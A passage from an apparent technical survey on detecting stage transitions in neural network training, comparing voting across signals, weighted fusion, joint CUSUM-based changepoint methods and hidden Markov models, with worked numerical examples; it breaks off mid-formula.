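Voting still does worse than the best single signal when the weakest signal is left out. With the other three signals and a quorum of two, the vote finds 0.70 of transitions at a false-boundary rate of 0.028, while the best signal alone finds 0.74 at the same rate.

The result reverses when the signals are equally good. If each of the four finds 0.7 of transitions, a quorum of two finds 0.92, still with a false-boundary rate of 0.052. One of these signals alone finds only about 0.57 at that false-boundary rate.

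The break-even point lies between these two cases. If the best signal finds 0.9 of transitions, the vote matches it when each of the other three finds about 0.49. An equal vote therefore makes sense when the signals are of similar quality, even if one is somewhat better. If one signal is much better than most of the others, the researcher should use it alone or give it more weight.

These calculations assume that every signal has some chance of finding every transition, but a signal may always miss one kind. Suppose only the LLC responds to a certain kind of change, and finds it with probability 0.9. A quorum of two then finds it only about a quarter of the time, almost always because another signal gives a false boundary in the same window.

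The regression model of Hoogland and colleagues may contain such a case. A vote that requires at least two of loss, curvature and the LLC to show a boundary would drop the one at step 320,000, which only the LLC showed. It would keep at most the other three LLC boundaries.

The false-boundary rate also depends on the tolerance. In a run with 20 quiet windows, the quorum of two gives about 1.0 false boundaries. Doubling the tolerance leaves only 10 quiet windows but raises each signal's chance of a false boundary in each window to 0.19, so the vote gives about 1.7 false boundaries per run.

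Researchers also vote informally, by plotting several curves together and looking for a point in training where most of them change. Olsson and colleagues used this method for part of their evidence on induction heads, which is persuasive because they also moved the transition by changing the architecture. If researchers neither run such an experiment nor decide in advance how close together the changes must be and how many curves must show one, it is hard to say how often the curves would seem to agree by chance.

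### Weighting the votes

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how to combine yes-or-no decisions from independent detectors with known error rates. Let h be the chance that a signal gives a boundary at a transition and f the chance that it gives one in a quiet window. Each signal then adds one of two amounts to a total score:

ln(h / f) if it has a boundary in the window

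ln((1 − h) / (1 − f)) if it has none

These are log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more likely the observation is if there was a transition than if there was not. If missed transitions and false boundaries are equally bad, the researcher accepts a boundary when their total exceeds ln((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of windows that contain a transition.

For the four unequal signals, the difference between having a boundary and having none is ln 81, ln 9, ln 9 and ln 3. These are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, so the rule amounts to giving the signals that many votes. If one window in 20 contains a transition, the formula requires 6 of the 9 votes. The rule then accepts a boundary only when it appears in the best signal and in at least one of the two middling signals.

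At a false-boundary rate of 0.052, this weighted vote finds 0.79 of transitions if some borderline cases are settled at random, slightly more than the equal vote's 0.77 but less than the 0.83 of the best signal alone. The weights cannot restore the information that each detector discarded when it reduced its evidence to a yes or a no. A boundary that barely passed the threshold counts as much as one that passed it easily, and a near miss counts as nothing. In the same normal model, a weighted sum of the four test statistics finds 0.94 of transitions at this false-boundary rate. With four equal signals, the sum finds 0.98 and the vote finds 0.92. There is therefore a good case for using the strength of each change when it is available.

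The weights also require estimates of h and f, and there may be few known transitions to estimate them from. If a signal found all ten known transitions in the tuning runs, its estimated miss rate is zero. The formula then gives an infinite penalty wherever that signal has no boundary, which rules out a boundary there even if all the other signals have one. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts gives an estimated h of about 0.95 and keeps the penalty finite.

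A cruder form of weighting needs no estimates. Mozilla's existing detector for changes in software performance was almost always right when it raised an alert, but it missed many changes. Besbes and colleagues accepted every change it reported and added any other change that enough of five other methods detected.

They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported changes that are correct) and recall (the share of real changes the method finds) into one number between 0 and 1. With a quorum of three, this rule scored 0.772, barely above the 0.768 of an equal vote among all six methods. The difference was much larger for strict quorums. The rule scored 0.726 when all five other methods had to agree, while an equal vote that required all six scored 0.577 because it discarded most of what the reliable detector had found.

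### Signals that share their errors

The arithmetic so far treats the signals' errors as independent, which is unlikely when all the signals come from the same checkpoints. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If m signals have errors with the same variance and a correlation of r between every pair, their average is as precise as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent signals. Four signals with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4. Ten count as about 1.6, and no number of them can count as more than 1.7.

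The formula describes averages, so it does not directly give the error rates of a vote. To calculate those, suppose that the four signals all give the same answer in 60% of windows and are independent in the rest, which produces a correlation of 0.6. For the four equal signals, a quorum of two now finds 0.79 of transitions instead of 0.92, and its false-boundary rate rises from 0.052 to 0.081. The vote is still better than one of the signals alone, which would find about 0.66 of transitions at the same false-boundary rate.

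Stricter quorums lose most of their advantage in this example because the signals are not independent. The false-boundary rate for a quorum of three rises from 0.004 under independence to 0.061, and the rate for all four signals rises from 0.0001 to 0.060. A researcher who assumed independence would expect almost no unanimous false boundaries, but they occur in about one quiet window in 17.

How much voting helps depends on the correlation between the signals' errors. Good signals all change at transitions, so correlating their whole curves would overstate their redundancy. A researcher can instead count how often two signals give false boundaries in the same quiet windows of the tuning runs. If there are too few false boundaries to count, the correlation between the signals' noise within stages is a rough substitute.

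The loss and the LLC are likely to share errors because the LLC estimate is calculated by subtracting the checkpoint's loss from the average loss of nearby weights and multiplying the difference by n·β. With a million training examples and the default β, the multiplier is about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 in the checkpoint's loss changes the LLC estimate by about 7 unless the same error appears in the average. Using the same data for both losses removes much of this error, but not the effect of a temporary spike. If a checkpoint is saved during a spike, its loss is unusually high and the sampler can easily find nearby weights with lower loss. The loss then jumps up and the LLC estimate jumps down at the same checkpoint, and a vote counts these jumps as agreement between two signals.

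Different signals can agree on a false boundary when one cause affects all of them. Suppose the training schedule cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its value. The random part of each weight update becomes much smaller, so the weights settle closer to the bottom of a low-loss region and the loss drops quickly. The curvature and the LLC may change because the weights have moved, and probe scores may rise because the activations have become less noisy. All four signals can then show a boundary at that step, even if the network computes nearly the same thing as before.

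To check, the researcher can go back to the last checkpoint before the cut and continue training without it. If the boundary disappears, the cut caused it. The cut might still have set off a real transition, so the researcher has to measure directly what the network computes to find out.

Slowly varying noise is another shared cause of false detections. Prabashwara and colleagues apply one detector to one series with several window sizes and vote over the results, so the same noise affects every vote. In their simulations, noise with very long-lasting correlations increased the number of false detections when the quorum was set to its default of half the votes. Raising the quorum reduced the problem, which suggests that different window sizes shared only some of their false detections. Neighbouring checkpoints in a training run have similar weights, so this kind of noise is a realistic concern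 for training signals.

### Scores from other time series

The scored tests of changepoint voting used data from outside neural network training. Besbes and colleagues used 174 series of software performance measurements in which eleven Mozilla engineers had marked the changes. Lukassen and colleagues used seven short series, each with one historically documented break, such as the fall in road casualties after Britain made seat belts compulsory. *WWAggr* (Stepikin, Romanenkova and Zaytsev, 2025) trained neural networks to score each moment of a series by how likely it is that a change has happened, then combined the scores of ten networks. Combining scores is not strictly voting, but it raises the same question of whether the combination performs better than its members.

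| Study | What it combined | F1 of the combination | F1 of the comparison | Did it beat the best member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | Four offline methods | 0.784 | 0.740 (best member) | Yes |
| Besbes and colleagues | Mozilla's detector and five similar methods | 0.768 | 0.706 (best member) | Yes |
| Besbes and colleagues | Four online methods | 0.491 | 0.671 (best member) | No |
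| Stepikin and colleagues | Ten networks of one type, on videos of explosions | 0.773 | 0.695 (one network) | Unknown |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Ten algorithms | 0.706 | 0.545 (one automatically chosen algorithm) | Unknown |

Offline methods examine the whole series at once, which is also possible with a finished training run. The four offline methods in the Mozilla study had similar tuned F1 scores, between 0.70 and 0.74. With a quorum of two, the vote had almost the same precision as the best of them (0.77 against 0.76) but higher recall (0.83 against 0.76). This is close to a fair comparison, which would be made at equal false-boundary rates. With a quorum of three, recall was about the same as the best single method's and precision rose to 0.86.

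Besbes and colleagues chose the four methods, their settings and the quorum using the same 174 series they used for scoring. They also chose the best single method's settings this way, but the vote benefited from the choice of members and quorum as well, so some of its 0.044 lead may be luck. The 11% improvement reported in the abstract is over Mozilla's existing detector, which was not one of the four. The improvement over the best of the four is about 6%.

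Of the four online methods, which process measurements as they arrive, the best had an F1 score of 0.671 and the others scored between 0.32 and 0.41. The scoring rule counts the start of each series as a change that every method finds, so even a method that reports nothing scores 0.407. One of the three weaker methods scored 0.408, which means it reported almost nothing. A quorum of two among the four methods found 39% of the changes, while the best method alone found 68%. The arithmetic of voting leads to this pattern when one detector is far better than the rest.

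In WWAggr, mixing weaker networks into an ensemble also lowered its score. On videos of explosions, Stepikin and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.773 from ten networks of their stronger supervised type, 0.621 from ten of the weaker type, and 0.684 from five of each. Any benefit from diversity was therefore smaller than the loss from using weaker networks. These scores are uncertain because only about 15 of the 315 test videos contain a change.

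The same experiments also, in effect, compared different quorums. Applying a threshold to the lowest of the ten scores requires all ten networks to pass it, while applying it to the highest requires only one. Averaged over all the networks and datasets, where 1 is the best rank, the lowest score ranked 5.1, a single network 4.8, the highest score 3.3 and the median 3.0. Requiring unanimity was therefore slightly worse than using one network. Stepikin and colleagues' own rule was the best, with an average rank of 1.2. It compares the distribution of all ten networks' scores just before and just after each moment, so it uses both the strength of the evidence and the disagreement between networks.

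Neither WWAggr nor the ten-algorithm study shows whether the combination beat its best member. Stepikin and colleagues compared each ensemble with a single network of the same type, which may not have been the best of the ten. Lukassen and colleagues compared their vote with an algorithm chosen for each series by a set of rules. The vote found six of the seven breaks with four false detections, and the chosen algorithms found three with one false detection. The vote had the higher F1 score, but these figures do not show which method would find more breaks at the same rate of false detections. Lukassen and colleagues also counted a detection as correct if it was within three points of the break. In the shortest series, which has 21 points, a boundary placed at random would be correct a third of the time.

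According to Lukassen and colleagues, *Unsupervised offline changepoint detection ensembles* (Katser et al., 2021) combines the cost functions of several detectors before searching for boundaries, rather than voting over boundaries each detector has already found.

All three scored studies combine different algorithms, or different copies of a network, on the same data, whereas a vote over loss, curvature, probe scores and the LLC combines different measurements of the same network. The noise in these measurements may be more independent than the noise in the results of several algorithms applied to one curve, which would favour the vote. But algorithms applied to the same curve can all detect a large change in it, while a transition may leave most of a network's signals unchanged. The Mozilla result therefore supports voting among similarly good detectors of the same change, but provides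 little evidence about transitions that appear in only one signal.

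## Running one changepoint method on all signals together

A joint method can detect a change that falls just below the threshold in all four signals. A vote would miss it because voting finds the boundaries in each signal separately before comparing them. At each candidate time, the joint method measures how much every signal changes, combines the measurements into one number, and uses that number to determine whether to place a boundary. The researcher first has to align the signals to the same checkpoints and express each one in units of its own noise.

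### The CUSUM statistic

Most joint methods start from the CUSUM statistic (short for cumulative sum), which compares a signal's mean before and after a candidate time. For a run with n checkpoints and a candidate boundary after checkpoint t, it is

W(t) = √(t(n − t)/n) · |mean after t − mean up to t| / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the signal's noise. The square root makes different candidate times comparable, because a mean over a few checkpoints is noisier than a mean over many. Suppose the noise is normal, independent between checkpoints and equally large throughout. In a run without changes, W(t) is then the size of a standard normal variable, and at any one candidate time it exceeds 1.96 in 5% of runs.

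For the values 5, 6, 5, 6, 2, 1, 2, 1, the means of the two halves are 5.5 and 1.5 and the square root is √2, so with σ = 1 the CUSUM statistic after the fourth value is 5.66. Its square, 32, is exactly how much a boundary there reduces the squared error of fitting a constant to each segment (from 34 to 2). Adding the squared CUSUM statistics of several signals therefore amounts to fitting constants to all of them at once and adding up the squared errors.

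A jump gives a larger CUSUM statistic when there are more checkpoints on both sides of it. A jump of height σ halfway through 100 checkpoints gives a statistic of about 5. The same jump gives only about 2.2 if it comes halfway through 20 checkpoints, or after the fifth checkpoint of 100.

### Combining the statistic across signals

Umezu and Takeuchi (2017), in *Selective Inference for Change Point Detection in Multi-dimensional Sequences*, describe joint detection as two steps: reduce the signals' CUSUM statistics to one number at each time, then find the time at which that number is largest. The main ways of doing the first step are:

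| Rule | Combined number at time t | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | W₁² + W₂² + … | Most signals change a little |
| Maximum | The largest W | One signal changes a lot |
| Thresholded sum | The sum of every W above a threshold | An unknown few change clearly |
| Penalised subset | The sum of W² over a chosen subset, minus a penalty that grows with the subset | The number that change varies |

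Changes that appear in only a few signals are probably common in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model of learning in which a network acquires many separate abilities, each perhaps abruptly. In this model, the overall loss still falls smoothly because the abilities matter for different parts of the data. The signal from a probe for one ability would then jump while the loss barely changed.

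*Multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2015) introduces the thresholded sum and illustrates it with two simulations of 100 series each. In one, only one series changed. The other 99 obscured the change in the average, which peaked far from the true time, but the maximum and the thresholded sum both located it. In the other simulation, half the series changed, but strong correlation between successive values produced large CUSUM statistics at the wrong times. The maximum peaked at one of those times, while the average and the thresholded sum located the true change.

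The thresholded sum is above zero whenever at least one signal passes the threshold, and Cho and Fryzlewicz treat any sustained positive value as a change. Their rule for detecting a change is therefore very close to checking whether the maximum across signals passes the threshold. Summing mostly improves the estimate of when the change happened.

Tickle, Eckley and Fearnhead (2021), in *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure*, let each change affect only some of the series. Their method, SUBSET, accepts a change in p of the d signals if the sum of those signals' W² exceeds

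the smaller of β + αp and K

Here β is the base penalty for a boundary, α is the added penalty for each signal that changes, and K caps the total penalty when many signals change. The recommended values are α = 2 ln d and K = β + d + √(2βd), where d is the number of signals. With four signals, 100 checkpoints and β = 2 ln 100, a change in one signal must have a W² of about 12.0 to count as a boundary, and a change in all four must have a total W² of about 20.3. The cap is 21.8, so it never applies. With twelve signals, it applies when six or more change.

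SUBSET also lists as changed every signal with W² above α. With only four signals, this puts the threshold for W at about 1.67, which an unaffected signal exceeds by chance about 10% of the time. Tickle and colleagues add a second pass that checks each signal separately against the final boundaries, mainly to stop a strong change nearby from distorting the list of changed signals.

### Four signals at one candidate time

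The following probabilities are calculated rather than measured in training runs. They assume a fixed candidate time, independent normal noise in all four signals, and a 5% false alarm rate for each rule. The threshold is 1.96 for W from one signal, 2.50 for the maximum, and 9.49 for the sum of squares. The maximum has a higher threshold than one signal because each signal is allowed only a quarter of the 5%. Shifts are in standard errors, so a shift of 3 means the CUSUM statistic averages about 3.

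| Signals that change | Shift in each | Detection by one changed signal alone | Detection by the maximum | Detection by the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The sum's detection probability is 0.66 in every row because it depends only on the total of the squared shifts, which is always 9. Adding three unresponsive signals to a good one lowers the detection probability from 0.85 to 0.66, because the threshold has to allow for the noise of all four. Combining four weak responses raises it from 0.32 to 0.66. If the best signal shifts by 3, the sum matches that signal's detection probability only when each of the other three shifts by about 1.2.

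So stacking helps detection when a transition moves several signals by similar, modest amounts, and hurts it somewhat when nearly all of the change is in one signal. Taking the maximum is a reasonable choice for a researcher who doesn't know which signal will respond. If only one of the four signals changes, the maximum detects the transition with probability 0.70, compared with an average of 0.25 for watching one signal picked at random.

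Knowing the direction of each change helps more than any choice in the table. If earlier runs have shown that all four signals respond equally, and which way each one moves, the researcher can add the signed CUSUM statistics instead of their squares and divide the sum by 2. The result has a noise level of 1 and an average shift of 3, so it detects the change in the last row with probability 0.85.

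Real detectors also have to search for the time of the change. With 100 checkpoints there are 99 candidate times, and splitting the 5% false-alarm rate equally between them raises the threshold for a single signal to about 3.5. A shift of 3 then exceeds the threshold at the correct time with probability 0.32 instead of 0.85. This threshold is too strict, because neighbouring candidate times use almost the same data. Tickle and colleagues recommend setting β by simulating data with no change, because their theoretical penalties are conservative for the same reason.

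### Comparisons on simulated series

*Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) compares the sum and the maximum for ten sensors. It uses the online form of CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and restarts whenever the total falls below zero. All the rules had the same average time between false alarms (30,000 measurements). The maximum raised the alarm sooner when one or two sensors changed, and the sum did when three or more changed. Detection delay matters less for a finished training run, but the result suggests that the sum can do better even when a change affects fewer than half of the signals.

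Watson and colleagues also averaged only the sensors above a cutoff, which gave results between those of the sum and the maximum. The best cutoff depends on how many sensors change, which is usually unknown. In another simulation, a cutoff set at 60% of the largest current sensor value worked better than a fixed one.

Tickle and colleagues' simulations with twelve series are closer to the problem here, because they search a finished record for several changes. Each record had 1,000 time points and three changes, and each change moved every affected series by one noise standard deviation. A change counted as missed if no boundary lay within seven points of it. The average number missed, out of three, was:

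| Series affected by the three changes | SUBSET | Thresholded sum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 12, 2, 12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 2, 12, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.10 |

The average was the best rule when all the series changed and by far the worst when only two did. In the last row, it also gave 0.95 false boundaries per record, compared with 0.16 for SUBSET. SUBSET was never far from the best, so it is a sensible choice when the number of responding signals is unknown.

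These changes were easy to detect, though, because with so many time points each one is 7 to 12 standard errors in every affected series. The noise was also independent, and the comparison did not include testing one of the affected series alone. The simulations are therefore good evidence about which combination to use, but they provide no evidence about whether to combine signals at all.

A researcher could also run the sum and the maximum separately and merge their p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no change. Wang and Feng (2022), in *Computationally efficient and data-adaptive changepoint inference in high dimension*, prove that when there is no change, certain versions of the sum and maximum become independent as the number of series grows without limit, which makes merging simple. But with four signals, the largest W² is a big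 part of the sum, so the researcher would have to work out the joint threshold by simulation.

### From one boundary to many

Binary segmentation uses a test for one change to find multiple boundaries. It applies the test to the whole run, splits the run at any boundary it finds, and repeats the test on each part until no combined statistic passes the threshold.

The weakness of binary segmentation is that two changes can hide each other. For example, a signal's mean might be 0 for 40 checkpoints, 1 for the next 20 and 0 for the last 40, with σ = 1. On the whole run, the CUSUM statistic at the first change averages only about 1.6, because the mean of all later checkpoints is a third. On the first 60 checkpoints alone, it averages about 3.7. Wild binary segmentation therefore runs the test on many random intervals, since some may contain only one change. Tickle and colleagues used 1,000 intervals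 for SUBSET. Ordinary binary segmentation could miss a short-lived change such as a brief dip in the LLC.

*Optimal multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional data* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2020) uses local windows instead. At each candidate time, it compares the r checkpoints just before with the r just after, for several values of r. It works from the narrowest windows to the widest and discards or merges detections that overlap. If none of the local tests gives a false alarm, the final segmentation has no spurious boundaries.

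PELT searches over whole segmentations. It builds on a recursion that *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) sets out in detail. Let F(s) be the lowest possible total, errors plus penalties, for the first s checkpoints. The last segment must start just after some earlier checkpoint r, so

F(s) = the smallest value, over all r < s, of F(r) + error of one segment from r + 1 to s + penalty

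with F(0) set to minus the penalty so that the first segment is free. In the example with eight values and a penalty of 3, F(4) is 1. Starting the last segment after the fourth value gives F(8) = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, while a single segment for all eight gives 34.

PELT saves time by dropping values of r that can no longer be the best last boundary. If F(r) plus the error of the segment from r + 1 to s is at least F(s), PELT can drop r for all longer stretches, because a boundary at s would do at least as well. In the example this rules out r = 0 after the eighth value, so PELT no longer considers segments that run from the start of the series past that point. According to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the series if, among other conditions, the number of changes also grows with the length. A training run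 may not meet this condition, since it may have only a few stages however many checkpoints there are. This hardly matters, because 200 checkpoints give only 20,100 segments to check even if no values of r are dropped.

When PELT runs on several signals, it sums their squared errors within each segment. Each boundary gives every signal a new mean, so the penalty per boundary has to rise with the number of signals. With the common penalty of ln n per parameter and 100 checkpoints, the penalty for a boundary is 4.6 for one signal and 18.4 for four. Placing a boundary at a change of 3 standard errors in one signal reduces the squared error by about 9, which is enough if PELT runs on that signal alone but only half of what it needs with all four.

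Letting each boundary affect only some signals would fix this, but PELT's recursion would no longer work. The recursion scores each segment separately, and a signal that does not change at a boundary keeps the same mean on both sides, so the error of one segment would depend on its neighbours. In practice, the researcher has to choose between an exact search that assumes all signals change together and an approximate search, such as SUBSET's, that allows only some of them to change.

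### Changes other than in the mean

Methods based on the mean largely miss when a signal becomes more erratic but keeps the same mean, or when two signals stop rising and falling together. Kernel methods measure how similar each pair of checkpoints is and place boundaries so that similar checkpoints fall in the same segment. If each checkpoint is represented by a list of several signal values, the method compares whole lists and can detect changes in how the signals relate. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* uses both a squared-error cost and a kernel cost, but only on one signal at a time.

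The energy distance can also detect a change in distribution that leaves the mean unchanged. It is twice the average distance between a value before the boundary and a value after it, minus the average distance between two values before it and the average distance between two values after it. Suppose a signal alternates between −1 and 1, then between −3 and 3. Its mean is 0 throughout, but the energy distance is 2·3 − 1 − 3 = 2. It would be 0 if the distribution had not changed. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) extends PELT to detect such changes in a single series. For many series at once, *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (Zhao and Feng, 2026) compares the ranks of each series' values before and after a candidate time, then takes a sum, a maximum or a combination of the two.

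These methods are probably a second choice for training runs. Estimating a whole distribution takes more checkpoints than estimating a mean, and a probe that becomes less noisy as it improves would trigger a detection even if nothing had changed abruptly.

### How few checkpoints there are

*The Ignition Index* applied PELT to a single signal, the steepness with which probe accuracy rises from layer to layer, and found a boundary in the smaller of two Pythia models but none in the larger. Each segment had to contain at least three of the 19 checkpoints, so there were only 14 possible places for a boundary. The one at step 256 has nine checkpoints before it and ten from there on, and those ten cover more than 99% of the training steps.

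The result also depends heavily on one measurement. The later segment's mean of 66 includes a value near 300 at step 1,000, which the paper describes as a likely artefact of the curve fitting. The other nine values average about 40, much the same as before the boundary. The later segment is also not flat, since the signal was mostly between 10 and 30 from step 4,000 onwards.

In the larger model, the signal was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and near zero from step 4,000. The paper describes the high values as suspected artefacts too, so the method may have been right to find no boundary, but a researcher looking at the plot would probably have drawn one. With 19 noisy points, the penalty and a few bad fits can determine whether the method finds a boundary.

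Four signals at 19 checkpoints give 76 numbers, but adding signals does not add places for a boundary. There are still only 14, because at least three checkpoints are needed to establish the level on each side. The remedy is to save more checkpoints around the expected transition, which the researcher must arrange before or during training unless they can repeat part of the run.

### Smooth trends

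Changepoint methods that fit a constant to each segment approximate a slope with a staircase. Suppose a signal rises steadily by 20 noise standard deviations over 100 checkpoints. With a penalty of 4.6 per boundary, the total of error and penalty is lowest with about ten evenly spaced boundaries, none of which marks a real change. Stacking four such signals gives the same boundaries, because the error and the penalty both quadruple. The false boundaries would also look convincing, because all four signals would appear to step at the same times.

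The usual remedy is to model changes in slope. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) does this for measures of learning progress as the amount of labelled data grows. It fits each measure separately with connected straight lines, choosing the number of breakpoints with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. It then combines the results by a form of vote, requiring at least two measures to change slope near the same point, along with a change in which of them dominates.

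If a slope model's lines must join, it can follow a sudden jump only by placing two corners close together. The simple form of PELT also can't be used, because neighbouring segments share a point. Lines that need not join avoid both problems but take two parameters per signal in each segment. This doubles the penalty for four signals and 100 checkpoints to about 37, so only large changes would be detected.

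Another option is to keep the simple statistic but compute it over narrow local windows. A slope of 0.2 noise units per checkpoint produces a local CUSUM statistic of about 1.6 with five checkpoints on each side, but 12.6 with twenty. A jump of 5 noise units still produces 7.9 in the narrow window. Narrow windows miss small changes that only show up in long averages, which may be acceptable for a signal like the loss.

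### Noise that persists or changes size

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a signal that is above its trend at one checkpoint is likely to be above it at the next. If half of each deviation carries over to the next checkpoint, the variance of a segment's mean in a long run is three times what the independent-noise formula gives. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate at one candidate time then has a rate of about 26%. If 80% carries over, the rate is about 51%.

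Wang and Feng deal with this by replacing the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which adds in the covariances between values a few steps apart. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes real shifts harder to detect. When half of each deviation carries over to the next value, a shift of 3 standard errors under the ordinary variance becomes one of 1.7, and the detection probability falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Estimates of the long-run variance are also unreliable in short runs. If the researcher computes the estimate from the whole run, any real transition counts as persistent noise and raises the threshold for its own detection.

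The size of the noise can also vary during a run. If its standard deviation is 2 in the first half and 1 in the second, a single estimate for the whole run is about 1.6. A test using that estimate gives false alarms 12% of the time within the first half and 0.2% of the time within the second. Dividing by a local estimate instead makes these rates more even, but an estimate from ten checkpoints is typically off by about a quarter.

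A more general approach is to set the threshold by running the entire detector on data without transitions. Zhao and Feng do this by shuffling the time points many times and recomputing the statistic after each shuffle. They shuffle all the series in the same way, which preserves the correlations between them. But shuffling assumes that, without a change, all orders are equally likely. In a training run, it would destroy both the trend and the persistence of the noise, making the threshold too low.

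For training runs, it is better to fit a smooth trend to each signal, cut the residuals into blocks of consecutive checkpoints, and add randomly chosen blocks back to the trend. Each block has to include all the signals over the same checkpoints. The researcher then runs the detector on several hundred of these artificial runs and picks the threshold at which 5% of them produce a boundary. Blocks have to be longer than the noise persists, which can leave few to draw from. For example, a run of 50 checkpoints has only five separate blocks of ten. A very flexible trend absorbs the transitions, while a stiff one leaves them in the blocks as if they were noise.

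Using real control runs avoids these choices, if the controls resemble the runs of interest. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* set the thresholds for its CUSUM alarms on control runs with a different distribution of training data. Even the best pairings of signal and alarm rule then raised alarms in some runs where nothing had declined. Controls should share the architecture, the data and the learning-rate schedule. Training enough of them to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate may take more compute than measuring the signals.

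### Signals with correlated noise

The threshold of 9.49 for four signals assumes that their noise is independent. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.6, the sum of squares exceeds that threshold about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The standard remedy is whitening, which uses the noise covariance to transform the signals so that their noise is uncorrelated. Umezu and Takeuchi use one covariance matrix for correlations between series and another for correlations over time, and suggest estimating both from sequences known to contain no change.

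Whitening can make a change much easier to detect, or harder, depending on how the signals shift. With four signals whose correlations are 0.6, if one shifts by 3 standard errors and the others do not move, whitening raises the sum's detection probability to 0.94. This is better than testing that signal alone, because the other three help estimate how much of its movement is common noise. But if all four shift by 1.5 standard errors in the direction that common noise moves them, the whitened sum detects the change with probability 0.26, compared with 0.32 for a single signal. The plain sum, with its threshold raised to about 12.1, detects it with probability 0.43.

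The second case is worrying for training runs because many of the most interesting transitions should move the loss, the probes and the LLC together, which after whitening looks much like ordinary shared noise. Whitening seems most useful for finding a change in one signal against a background that affects all of them. The covariance is also hard to estimate, since four signals have four variances and six correlations, all of which can change during training. A researcher who expects broad transitions would do better not to whiten the signals and to correct the threshold with artificial runs.

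Umezu and Takeuchi also warn that a researcher who searches for the most striking time and signals, then computes an ordinary p-value there, will almost always find something significant. They derive p-values that account for this selection, assuming normal noise with a known covariance. The artificial runs also account for it if the detector repeats its whole search on each one.

### Signals that change at different times

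Stacking assumes that all the signals change at the same checkpoint. If one signal changes after checkpoint 40 of 100 and another after checkpoint 50, the joint method may place a single boundary between them, where neither signal changed. At checkpoint 40, the later signal's CUSUM statistic is only about 82% of its value at checkpoint 50, so a shift of 3 counts as about 2.4. The statistic falls off faster near the start of a run. For a change after checkpoint 10, its value at checkpoint 5 is about 69% of its value at checkpoint 10.

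Watson and colleagues had the same problem with a pollutant cloud that reaches sensors at different times. They kept the highest value that each sensor's statistic had reached so far and added up those values. For a finished training run, the researcher could take each signal's largest CUSUM statistic within a few checkpoints of the candidate time, then sum them. This gives every signal more chances to produce a large value from noise alone, so the threshold has to rise, and the sum no longer shows exactly when the change happened.

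## Fitting hidden states to many metrics

A changepoint method segments each run separately, so the researcher cannot tell from its output whether the second stage of one run corresponds to the second stage of another. A hidden Markov model (HMM) uses one set of states for many runs, so the researcher can match stages across runs and see whether a run skipped a stage or went back to an earlier one.

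### How the model works

At each checkpoint, the researcher measures d metrics and standardises them, which gives a list of d numbers. The model assumes that the run is always in one of K hidden states. A Gaussian HMM has three sets of parameters:

- the probability of starting in each state
- a transition matrix, which holds the probability of staying in a state or moving to each of the others between one checkpoint and the next
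- a mean and a covariance matrix for each state, which define the normal distribution that the d metrics follow in that state

If z₁, z₂, … are the lists of metrics and s₁, s₂, … are the states, the probability of a whole run is

P(s₁) · f(z₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · f(z₂ | s₂) · …

where f is the normal density for the state in question.

Suppose there is one metric and two states, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a run stays in its current state with probability 0.95. The log-likelihood of a reading z is then 2z − 2 higher in the upper state than in the lower one. Each switch lowers the path's log-likelihood by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, compared with staying. Visiting the upper state for a single reading of 3 among readings near 0 adds 4, but the two switches there and back subtract 5.9, so the most likely path stays in the lower state. Two readings of 3 in a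 row add 8, so the most likely path visits the upper state. This switching penalty works like the penalty in a changepoint method, except that the HMM estimates it from the data.

The standard way to fit the parameters is the Baum-Welch algorithm:

1. Start from a guess at all the parameters.
2. For every checkpoint, calculate the probability of each state, using the checkpoints before and after it.
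3. Recalculate each state's mean and covariance from all the checkpoints, weighted by those probabilities, and recalculate the transition matrix from the expected number of moves between states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so researchers usually run it from several random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

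The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of states for each run. A stage boundary lies wherever two neighbouring checkpoints have different states. The probabilities from step 2 show how sharp the boundary is. If the new state's probability rises from near 0 to near 1 between two neighbouring checkpoints, the boundary's position is precise, but if the rise takes 20 checkpoints, the exact position means little.

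To choose the number of states, researchers fit the model with several values of K and usually take the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + q · ln n

Here n is the number of observations and q is the number of parameters, which grows quickly. With 14 metrics, each state has 14 means and up to 105 distinct variances and covariances, so a five-state model can have 619 parameters.

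### Which metrics drove a change of state

Hu and colleagues, who introduced this use of HMMs, also worked out which metrics make the model assign a checkpoint to a state. They take the derivative of the log-probability of state k with respect to each metric. For every state h, let

g(h) = C(h)⁻¹ · (μ(h) − z)

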